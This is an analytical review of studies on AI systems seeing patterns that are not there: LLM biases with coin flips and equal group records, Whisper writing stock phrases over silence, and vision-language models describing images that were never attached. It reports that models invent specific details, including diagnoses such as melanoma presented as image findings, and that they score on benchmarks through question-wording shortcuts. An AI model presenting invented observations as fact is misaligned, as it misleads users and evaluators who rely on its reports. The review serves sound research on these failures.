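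After three heads in four flips, for example, the probability of another head is 4/6, or 67%. The models were from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 70 billion weights. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. Larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%, so they treated an uneven record as a stronger regularity than it was. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) finds that models without instruction training generally predicted flips better than the instruction-trained versions, so instruction training may cause some of the error.

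In a finance study, *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) had models from 2023 and 2024 forecast a random series in which each value partly depends on the last. The smaller models' forecasts implied a stronger dependence than the series had, while the larger models' forecasts implied a dependence close to the true one. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports that models playing a slot machine sometimes described recent outcomes as hot or cold streaks, although the outcomes were independent. Some models wrote about patterns much more often than others.

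Models are bad at producing random numbers, though a model that fails at this could still judge other people's random numbers correctly. When Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to generate coin flips, it avoided long runs, as people do. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), a small model with its reasoning switched off drew 42 every time it was asked to draw a number uniformly from a set.

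### Choosing between groups with equal records

Mai and colleagues tested whether language models report a relation between a group's size and its quality. They gave three tasks adapted from psychology to nine models, with 100 runs per model, and to 100 people per task. After exclusions, 99 people remained in each of the first two tasks and 91 in the third.

In the community task, the participant reads 39 statements about animals from two groups and chooses which group a new teammate should come from. In one statement a squirrel shares its winter nuts, and in another a monkey throws a stone at a barking dog. The larger group has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 good and 4 bad, so 69% of each group's acts are good. In the investment task, one company has 16 positive and 8 negative reports and the other has 8 positive and 4 negative, and the participant chooses which company's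 stock to buy.

The third task is about coincidences. In one scenario, emails between your boss and a coworker increase sharply the day before you are refused a promotion. In the other, the families of three construction company owners visit the same bed and breakfast, after which all three companies raise their prices and you profit from your shares. The participant rates how likely the events are to be connected, from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain".

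| | Chose the smaller community | Chose the smaller company | Average connection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
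| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the neutral result for the two choices and conclude that most models have a stronger illusion than people. The gap is large for communities but much less certain for companies, where the averages differ by 9 percentage points, which could plausibly be chance with only 99 people. Three of the nine models were not significantly below 50% on the investment task, and Gemma chose the smaller company most of the time.

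### Whether one half is the right baseline

The formula for coin flips gives a reason to prefer the larger group, while the 50% baseline assumes there is none. With a uniform prior, the expected share of good acts is 19/28 = 0.679 for the larger community and 10/15 = 0.667 for the smaller. For the companies, the figures are 17/26 = 0.654 and 9/14 = 0.643. The smaller record is weaker evidence, so its estimate stays closer to one half. Someone who wants the best teammate could therefore choose the larger group every time and score 0% on the measure in the table without making a mistake.

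A different prior reverses the preference. If you expect animals to behave well about 80% of the time, 69% is lower than expected, and the smaller group is the better choice because there is less evidence against it. Even someone who is indifferent doesn't have to choose each group half the time. In the community task, the researchers also told models that there was no right or wrong answer and excluded non-committal replies, so a model couldn't get credit for answering that the groups were equally good.

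So I don't think the choice rates alone show an error. People's 46% isn't more rational than GPT-4o's 5%. The control experiments, which Mai and colleagues ran on four of the models, are more informative because they show what the choices depend on. In one, both groups had the same number of statements and the same share of good ones. In another, the larger group had a slightly worse record. For the communities, the larger group had 16 good acts and 8 bad, and the smaller had 9 and 4. For the companies, the counts were 14 and 8 against 8 and 4. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model chose the smaller group, or the group that had originally been smaller.

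| Model | Community: original | Equal size | Larger group worse | Company: original | Equal size | Larger company worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 37 | 22 | 21 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 41 | 31 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17 | 52 | 28 | 48 | 64 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 48 | 35 | 30 | 46 | 40 |

Comparing the original and equal-size columns shows that the number of statements influences the choice. Making the groups equal in size raised the rate by 16 to 35 percentage points for the communities. The effect was smaller for the companies, and GPT-5.2 showed none. The objection about the baseline does not apply to this result, because the comparison is between each model and itself.

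When the larger group was worse, a uniform prior favours the smaller one, by 0.667 to 0.654 for the communities and 0.643 to 0.625 for the companies. Models still chose the larger group more often in seven of the eight cases. Whether this is an error also depends on the prior. The uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act to each record. If you add three of each instead, the larger community is slightly ahead again, at 0.633 to 0.632. For the companies, it takes more than four of each. The records in this control are so similar that a mildly sceptical reasoner could choose either group.

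A further control provides a better argument against the models. Both communities had 13 statements, but one had 7 good acts and the other had 9. With a uniform prior, the expected shares of good acts are 0.533 and 0.667, a gap of 13 percentage points. GPT-4o chose the worse group 30% of the time. In the original task, where the expected shares differ by about 1 point, it chose the smaller group 5% of the time.

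The other three models also followed the tiny difference in expected share at least as strictly as the large one. If they were choosing by expected share, they should have followed the large difference more strictly. Counting good acts explains their choices better, because the counts differed much more where the difference in share was tiny (18 against 9) than where it was large (9 against 7).

The models' written explanations fit this account. Mai and colleagues classified them by hand and found that many described a general impression that one group had more positive examples. So choosing the larger group may be defensible, but the models don't seem to choose it for the reason that would justify it.

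### A test where the right answer is zero

Mai and colleagues had to infer a belief from a choice, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked about the belief directly in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* They wrote 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 patient records in which patients recovered at the same rate with and without a treatment. The models had to rate the treatment's effectiveness on a scale up to 100, where 0 means it doesn't work.

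The median ratings were 75.7 for GPT-4o Mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o Mini never answered 0, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 4.6% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 20.5%. Made-up names for the disease and treatment didn't lower the ratings, so the models weren't simply relying on what they had learned about real drugs.

Uncertainty can justify a rating above zero here, because a small sample can't rule out a modest benefit and the scale has no negative values. Suppose that half of the patients took the drug, that 40% recovered in each half, and that the rating means the gain in recovery rate in percentage points. Then a reasoner with no prior opinion about the drug should answer roughly 9 with 20 patients and 4 with 100, both far below 45.

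The scale is a weaker point of the study. The instructions described 50 as "quite effective", and Carro and colleagues note that models may avoid extreme numbers such as 0. A yes-or-no question would help show whether the models inferred an effect or only avoided the end of the scale. The models were also older, and the researchers didn't ask them to reason step by step. Still, I think this is better evidence of a false pattern than the choice between communities, because the records contain no difference for the model to report.

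### Coincidences that might not be coincidences

The connection ratings have a different problem. Nothing in the coincidence scenarios guarantees that the events are unrelated, so the scenarios aren't structureless data. If three competitors' families meet at the same place and all three companies then raise their prices, it's reasonable to suspect collusion, and a rating of 5 ("somewhat likely") isn't obviously too high.

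The models' ratings changed with the evidence. When Mai and colleagues reordered events so that a connection made little sense, the four models gave average ratings between 2.55 and 2.67. With direct evidence of a connection, the averages were between 6.61 and 6.98. On the original stories, the averages ranged from 4.58 for Qwen to 6.24 for GPT-5.2, and all four stayed above 4 when eight more scenarios were added.

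GPT-5.2's rating of 6.24 is hard to defend, since it is closer to the model's rating with direct proof (6.98) than to the scale's "uncertain" point. The experiment shows that most models rated the connection higher than people did, but because there is no correct rating, it can't show how wrong either group was.

### Reminders and changes to internal features

Mai and colleagues also tried to reduce the effects by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This narrowed the average gap between models and people from 31 to 20 percentage points for the communities and from 9 to 6 for the companies.

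The researchers tested a stronger reminder on three small open models, instructing them to calculate the proportion of positive statements for each group and ignore the total number. The reminder included an example with equal proportions. DeepSeek's rate of choosing the smaller community rose from 28% to 50%, but Llama's rose only from 17% to 25% and Gemma's from 11% to 24%.

The reminder is relevant to the objection about priors because it replaces the open question of which group you would prefer with an explicit criterion on which the groups are tied. Either choice was consistent with that criterion, but Llama and Gemma still chose the larger group about three times out of four. The number of statements influenced them even after the prompt had called it irrelevant. They may have miscounted the 39 statements or stopped counting them, and larger models might follow the instruction better.

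For the coincidences, the reminder was an instruction to give alternative explanations and acknowledge uncertainty. With it, ratings fell by 17% to 26%. DeepSeek's rating fell from 4.14 to 3.44, below the midpoint, so the reminder seems to have encouraged low ratings in general, at least for this model.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause inside the three models. These small networks split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the community task, features related to negative behaviour became 9% to 17% more active with the reminder. Mai and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention towards the bad acts, but the reminder contains words such as "harmful" and "careless", which could activate the same features. A control reminder of similar length had smaller or less consistent effects, but it only asked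 for a clear and well-formatted choice, so it presumably lacked those words.

To test whether the features affect the answers, the researchers took the ten that had changed most and added the same changes to the model's internal activity while it answered without the reminder, a technique called steering. Llama's rate of choosing the smaller community rose from 17% to 35%, DeepSeek's from 28% to 57%, and Gemma's from 11% to 32%. Llama's average connection rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48.

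The controls make this result less impressive. Steering Llama with ten randomly selected features, each changed by as much as the reminder had changed it, raised the rate to 29%. That increase is two thirds of the full effect, and with about 100 runs per condition, 29% and 35% are too close to tell apart. The random features also produced slightly less than half of the reduction in connection ratings.

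Reversing the changes should have strengthened the preference for the larger group, but the rate stayed at 19%, and many answers became unusable. Adding a random direction of the same size, unrelated to any feature, had almost no effect. So the reminder seems to change something inside the model that affects its choices, but the experiment doesn't show that the ten selected features are what matters in the community task.

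## A speech recogniser that transcribes silence

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, often writes words when nobody is speaking. The wording of the question partly caused the false rules reported for random numbers, but Whisper's input is normally just sound. Whisper can also abstain by using a special token for "no speech".

### From sound to words

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that had transcripts on the internet. Whisper processes a recording in segments of 30 seconds:

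1. A program converts the sound into a grid of numbers that records its strength in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds.
2. A network called the encoder turns the grid into a sequence of vectors that summarises the sound.
3. A second network, the decoder, predicts one token at a time from this summary and the tokens so far. It starts with a token for the language, or with the no-speech token.
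4. The decoder keeps adding words until it produces a token that ends the transcript.

Radford and colleagues describe the decoder as an "audio-conditional language model". For a transcript W and a sound S, its probabilities should approximate

P(W | S) ∝ P(W) × P(S | W).

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains the words that Whisper writes over silence in terms of P(W) and P(S | W). P(W) is the learned prior for the words W, which is high for common phrases, and P(S | W) measures how well the sound S fits those words. If a sound fits every phrase equally badly, only the prior separates them, so the most common phrase ranks highest.

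The explanation is incomplete, because the empty transcript is also a possible W and fits silence much better than any phrase does. Suppose its prior is only 1%, but a quiet hiss is 1,000 times as likely when nobody is speaking as when somebody is. The empty transcript then has a posterior probability of (0.01 × 1,000)/(0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99), or about 91%. So a strong prior for text can't produce "thank you" from silence unless Whisper also gives too little weight to the evidence in the audio that nobody is speaking.

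Two features of the training data probably explain these false transcripts. Radford and colleagues included segments without speech, but sampled them less often than the rest. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that nobody checked the transcripts by hand, so some silence, noise and music probably came with unrelated text. For example, a video might end with music and the caption "thanks for watching".

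Early versions of Whisper similarly guessed speakers' names, usually wrongly, because many training transcripts named the speaker. Brief further training on transcripts without speaker names stopped this.

Whisper's software filters out silent segments by discarding the text if the no-speech token has a probability above 60% and the average log-probability of the text's tokens is below −1 (about 37% per token). Aparin and colleagues found that false transcripts often pass the filter because the decoder gives them a high probability and the no-speech token a low one.

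### Why the published rates disagree

Zolkepli tested several versions of Whisper on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room. The large-v3 version produced output for every clip, and 61.9% of those outputs contained words. The rest were wordless, such as a single full stop.

The 61.9% figure represents 26 of the 42 clips, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 76%. The clips also vary less than 42 different noises would, because they combine six background noises with seven lengths. The same model wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips, though some may contain singing, and for 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds with no voices.

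In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues report a much lower rate of 40.3% for large-v3, from 301,317 files. They removed all music and didn't count outputs containing only punctuation.

Three further studies ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of city sounds. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) counted any output. Aparin and colleagues counted only output that Whisper's own filter would let through. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) used a stricter filter that discards text whenever the no-speech probability exceeds 60%, however probable the text is.

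| Study | Recordings | What counts as a false transcript | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | Room tone | Any output | 100% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone | Words | 61.9% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed sounds, noise and silence | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | City sounds | Any output | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | City sounds | Output that passes Whisper's filter | 95.98% |
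| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | City sounds | Output that passes a stricter filter | 76.08% |

The rate of false text also depends on the length of the clip. Barański and colleagues cut or joined the same 200 recordings to different lengths and got false text from 52.1% of them at 1 second, 11.6% at 10 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds.

### The stock phrases

A few phrases make up much of the false text. In the large collection, "thank you" made up 24.76% of false transcripts and "thanks for watching" 10.32%. A credit for the volunteer subtitlers of Amara.org also appeared, which suggests that the phrases came from video captions. Wang and colleagues found that large-v3 transcribed 55.2% of all the city-sound clips as "so".

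Changing the length of a recording usually changed the false text too, so the text depends only loosely on the sound. We would expect this if the learned prior supplies the words. Some of the false text does describe the recording, though. "Meow" was among the common outputs, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give the example of a barking dog that Whisper transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog".

### Speakers who pause

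Koenecke, Choi and colleagues first drew wide attention to false transcripts in *Careless Whisper* (2024). In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 short interview segments through Whisper, including some from speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented phrases or sentences in about 1.4% of the segments. The rate was low partly because the segments contained speech. The search also missed any invention that was identical in two separate runs.

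Thirty-eight percent of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. One speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses are one likely reason, since 41% of the recording time for speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others. In Koenecke and colleagues' regression, a difference of that size raises the odds of invented text by about 28%. The gap between the groups is larger than that, so pauses probably aren't the only cause.

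By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments that had produced inventions still did so. A follow-up study, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), used transcripts from October 2023 and confirmed 56 inventions, 53 of them for speakers with aphasia. It also cites reporting that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed over 7 million doctor visits.

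To test the effect of gaps directly, Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings of speech that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sound before or after them. The share with detectable false text rose from zero to 0.3% with 1 second of added sound, 11.9% with 10 seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. The steep rise came once a recording no longer fitted into one 30-second segment. Most of the errors were loops, in which Whisper repeated a piece of text.

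In another test, removing the non-speech parts with a separate voice detector cut the rate from 21.3% to 0.2%. But voice detectors also make mistakes. Deleting known stock phrases from the transcript also removes any "thank you" that someone actually said.

Other recognisers can make the same kind of error. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text from five competing companies' recognisers and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they had chosen test segments on which Whisper failed, which favours the competitors. Mei and colleagues did not select segments this way and also found no invented text from five other services. But in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), the newer recognisers Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise files.

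### Training on silence alone

Training Whisper on more examples of silence alone did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained large-v3's whole decoder on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. Afterwards, the model produced text for only 0.01% of the city sounds, but its word error rate on clearly read English rose from 2.12% to 100%, the score an empty transcript would get.

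Every training example had the same correct answer, an empty transcript, so the decoder could score perfectly without using the sound. In terms of the formula, training raised the prior for an empty transcript but did not teach the decoder to distinguish silence from speech. Hein and colleagues avoided this problem with their image classifiers by training them on both noise and ordinary photographs.

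Zolkepli found a milder version in a public model trained on Malay speech and non-speech audio. The model wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the Whisper version it was based on. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech.

### Adding spoken versions of the stock phrases

Zolkepli then tested whether Whisper could learn the distinction if both answers appeared in training. The first training mix had 36,183 clips. In 77% of them nobody spoke, so the correct transcript was empty. Most of the rest were Malay speech. The second mix added 22,845 clips in which synthetic voices say Whisper's stock phrases in many languages, so a phrase such as "thank you for watching" was now the correct transcript when a voice said it.

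Zolkepli trained large-v3 on both mixes with each of 33 settings, which gave matched pairs of models. The test for false text used 4,421 real recordings in which a voice detector found no speech. In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the spoken phrases reduced the share of these recordings for which the model produced words, by a median of 11.8 percentage points. In 32 pairs, it also raised the share of spoken phrases that the model recovered, by a median of 18.6 points.

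Each run used 16,000 clips, so the models trained on the second mix had about 7,600 examples with an empty transcript instead of 12,300. They still wrote fewer words for recordings without speech. They may have learned to use the sound, since training on fewer empty transcripts would not have given them a stronger prior for silence.

The experiment doesn't establish that the stock phrases were responsible. The extra clips also added speech from dozens of languages, while most of the speech in the first mix was Malay. Adding the same number of ordinary phrases would have separated the two explanations. The phrase test also used synthetic voices, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the voice generator. The result of 31 of 33 is weaker evidence than it sounds because all the pairs shared the same training clips.

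The model Zolkepli picks as the best wrote words on one silent clip (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%). The table compares it with the original model and with one that had the same settings but no spoken stock phrases.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Twin without spoken phrases | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
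| Word error rate, English | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

The best model comes from one of the two pairs in which the spoken phrases increased false text. The other model in that pair produced less false text but missed almost half of the spoken phrases. Both models slightly exceed the 4% limit on English errors that Zolkepli set for a usable model, and the best model is worse than the original across the 58 languages.

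The original model's 99.9% rate is partly a result of how the recordings were chosen. Zolkepli built much of this collection by running large-v3 on recordings and keeping those where it wrote words but no speech was detected. Selection alone doesn't explain the improvement, since most of the models trained without the spoken phrases still wrote words on more than 90% of the recordings. But even the best model wrote words on nearly half of them.

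### Where the behaviour sits in the network

Several groups have looked for the part of Whisper that produces the false text. Wang and colleagues switched off attention heads, which here combine information from the tokens written so far. Each layer of large-v3's decoder has 20 heads. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 reduced the rate of false text on city sounds from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. Training only these heads on non-speech audio worked better, giving a false-text rate of 15.51% and a word error rate of 2.19%.

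The description "three heads" makes the cause sound more local than it is. Wang and colleagues used the same three head numbers in all 32 layers of the decoder, or 96 of its 640 heads. Zolkepli's results also point to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Training was more effective when it changed these layers in both the decoder and encoder as well as the attention layers.

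Aparin and colleagues changed the encoder instead. They used a sparse autoencoder to pick ten features that helped predict which non-speech clips would produce text, then shifted those features in two encoder layers. The rate across their test recordings fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. English transcription became moderately less accurate, but the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9.29% to 59.92%, partly because the autoencoder itself distorted Chinese speech.

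Aparin and colleagues conclude that the problem lies at least partly in the encoder, since its summary already differs between clips that produce text and clips that don't. That is reasonable, but the experiment can't rule out a faulty decoder, because changing the summary could compensate for a decoder that wrongly produces text from a good summary of silence.

The decoder's internal activity does contain evidence that something is wrong. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, detected false transcripts of real speech better from this activity than from the text. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a simple classifier using such activity could tell good transcripts from badly degraded ones with 83.6% accuracy on one dataset.

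Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used such internal differences. They compared non-speech clips that produced text with those that Whisper correctly rejected, and found the four directions in the activity of the decoder's 28th layer that best separated the two groups. They then removed the activity along those directions whenever Whisper initially gave the no-speech token a probability of at least 5%. This raised the token's probability on many non-speech clips, and the rate on city sounds fell from 76.08% to 2.74%. On clear English speech, the share of clips that Whisper wrongly rejected as silent rose from 0.04% to 2.86%.

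## Vision-language models that describe missing images

Vision-language models can describe an image that nobody attached, much as Whisper writes stock phrases over silence. In these models, a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, and a smaller network, the projector, converts the vectors into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then predicts an answer from the image and the question. Without an image, it receives only the question, so any visual detail it reports is invented.

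### Questions sent without their images

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and floor plans. They sent the questions, with no image attached, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 also graded the answers, counting each one as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

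On average, the models produced mirages, or descriptions of missing images, more than 60% of the time. The invented details were often specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd.

The researchers then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluations often do. Most models now produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction presupposes an image, just as the prompt in the number-series experiment presupposed a pattern.

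Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat interfaces, which Asadi and colleagues attribute to added safeguards. Including "Number of attachments: 1" in the message raised the rates again.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. A quarter of their 19,004 inputs had the right image. The other three quarters had a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as a different chest X-ray) or a wrong image of another kind. With an ordinary prompt, models answered despite an invalid image on 57.3% to 75.0% of all inputs, which means they answered between 76% and 100% of the invalid inputs. No one appears to have published comparable rates for the strongest models of late 2026.

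### Diagnoses from nothing

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, without attaching any images. Gemini often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often named a disease. These diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

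The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, imitating the information that software adds when a user uploads an image. The experiment resembles an upload that fails after the software has counted it. A guess could reasonably lean towards disease, since a person who asks for a diagnosis is more likely than average to be ill, but Gemini presented its diagnoses as findings from an image.

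### Pretending and guessing

Models can often answer benchmark questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks and found that the models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. Some of this accuracy comes from lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps two thirds of its accuracy.

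GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks without the images, under two different prompts. The first was the usual benchmark prompt, with an instruction to answer from the image. The second added a statement that the image had been removed and an instruction to make a best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 did worse in 23 with the second prompt, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

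GPT-5.1 had the same question and answer options whether it was told to guess or answered as if it had the image, so it must have used them differently. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models reason cautiously from obvious clues when told to guess, but otherwise also exploit hidden patterns in how people write benchmark questions. In a separate test, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which also suggests that models learn such patterns.

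The comparison doesn't establish that there are two ways of reasoning. The guessing prompt also required a written reason, which might have changed the answers. The prompt was presumably also less like the benchmark questions in the training data, so the model may have recalled fewer of their patterns. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who use a guessing prompt to find questions that don't need an image will probably miss some.

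### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion weights, on 100,000 of its questions and answers. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

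The text-only model had learned shortcuts in the wording of the questions and answer options, and these shortcuts also worked on held-out questions from the same benchmark. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 of these questions, so the comparison does not show who is better at reading X-rays. With a real patient, the model would have no information about the lungs beyond what the question contained.

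### Removing questions that models can answer blind

To make benchmarks depend more on images, Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA (microscopy), 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

Each model alone answered between 32% and 50% of the questions correctly without images, so these figures don't mean that a model can answer three quarters of them from the text. The rule also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. With five options per question, it would remove about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) if three models chose at random.

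In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Ahmed, Miah and colleagues applied the same rule to five models on a mixture of benchmarks. The rule flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions, but it would have flagged 69.9% if the models had guessed at random. It flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, where guesses rarely succeed. GPT-5.5, one of the five models, returned empty answers to 79% of the questions without images, which lowers the share flagged.

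Each model's own accuracy is better evidence that the text contains clues to the answers. On MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, the three models scored between 32% and 49% without images, compared with an expected 20% for random guessing.

Without images, none of the three models had correctly answered any of the MMMU-Pro questions left after the removal. With images, they answered 67% to 73% of them correctly. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they answered only 15% to 23% correctly with images, about the level of guessing. The models clearly use images for some kinds of question, but the images hardly helped with the remaining microscopy questions.

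### How little the image can add

Ahmed and colleagues argue that mirages follow from the training objective. In ordinary training, a model receives an image V and a question Q, and the objective rewards it for giving a high probability to the correct answer A. If it gives that answer the probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits. A model that ignores the image can at best learn how often each answer goes with each question. Its average loss is then H(A|Q), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. The best model that uses the image has an average loss of H(A|Q,V). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

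I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V).

Suppose that the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" 90% of the time. A model that ignores the image should give "no" a probability of 0.9 every time. Its average loss is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

A model that read every image perfectly would have a loss of zero, so using the image can lower the loss by at most 0.47 bits. If the images are hard to read and leave an average uncertainty of 0.3 bits, using them lowers it by only 0.17 bits. But if a question asks for a number on an invoice and 1,000 numbers are equally likely, ignoring the image raises the loss by about 10 bits.

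Training still penalizes the model slightly for ignoring images, so the argument doesn't prove that it will learn to ignore them. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language model has trained extensively on text before being connected to a vision encoder. It can therefore reduce the loss quickly by using the question, which leaves less pressure to learn from the image.

Their measurements fit this only loosely. Across five models, including the image raised accuracy by an average of 77 percentage points on questions about documents but by only 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM. Responses stating that the image was needed were also more common for questions about documents or text in photographs. However, this relationship nearly disappears when multiple-choice and open-ended questions are analyzed separately. Question format may therefore explain much of it, since a list of options encourages a model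 to pick one.

### Why training leaves blank images open

The small value of the image explains why a model might neglect an image that is present. Blank or missing images need a different explanation. The training loss is an average over the training examples, so if every example has a suitable image, the model's response to a blank image has no effect on the loss. Declining to describe a blank image and describing a tumour in it therefore result in the same loss, and the model's response depends on how it generalises from other examples.

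Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap with images that would be likely for the question:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(image | question) × P(answer | question, image),

where the sum runs over possible images. With accurate probabilities, this average is exactly the best prediction anyone could make from the question alone. Answering from an imaginary typical image therefore needn't reduce accuracy, which fits the high scores without images.

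The same assumption could explain Gemini's lean towards disease. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so a typical training image may show a disease. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on models filling the gap in this way, which the formula doesn't establish.

### Training with blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues then added the missing cases to the training data. Each of 3,000 questions appeared four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. They trained the model to give the correct answer in the first case and a sentence declining to answer in the others. In an earlier, separate stage, they had trained the projector to match questions with their images.

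They applied the method to ten models, training some more than once with different random seeds, which gave 15 trained versions. On 1,000 new questions, the original models gave mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images, and the trained versions did so for 2.9% to 18.1%.

GPT-5.5 graded the answers, using descriptions of the images that the models had received. When people checked a sample, they found fewer mirages than GPT-5.5 had, but they agreed that the training helped. For one model, their estimate of the mirage rate fell from 39.4% to 11.8% with training.

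The training also made models decline to answer questions about valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 2.6% of these questions before training. Across four training runs with different seeds, the rate rose to between 3.5% and 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages declined most often. The 2.9% at the bottom of the headline range comes from a version of InternVL3-8B that wrongly declined 44.3% of valid images, and whose accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

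Developers can adjust this trade-off after training. For one version of Qwen, making the first word of the refusal less probable cut wrongful refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

### Which training examples mattered

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples. The table gives the percentage of mirages for each type of invalid image and the percentage of valid images that the model wrongly declined.

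| Training examples | All invalid images | Blank | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, other kind | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7 | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 96.4 | 100 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0 |
| Right and blank images | 61.1 | 0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0 |
| Right images, with some unanswerable questions | 77.3 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1 | 0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
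| Right and blank images, plus random wrong ones | 5.8 | 0 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 24.0 |

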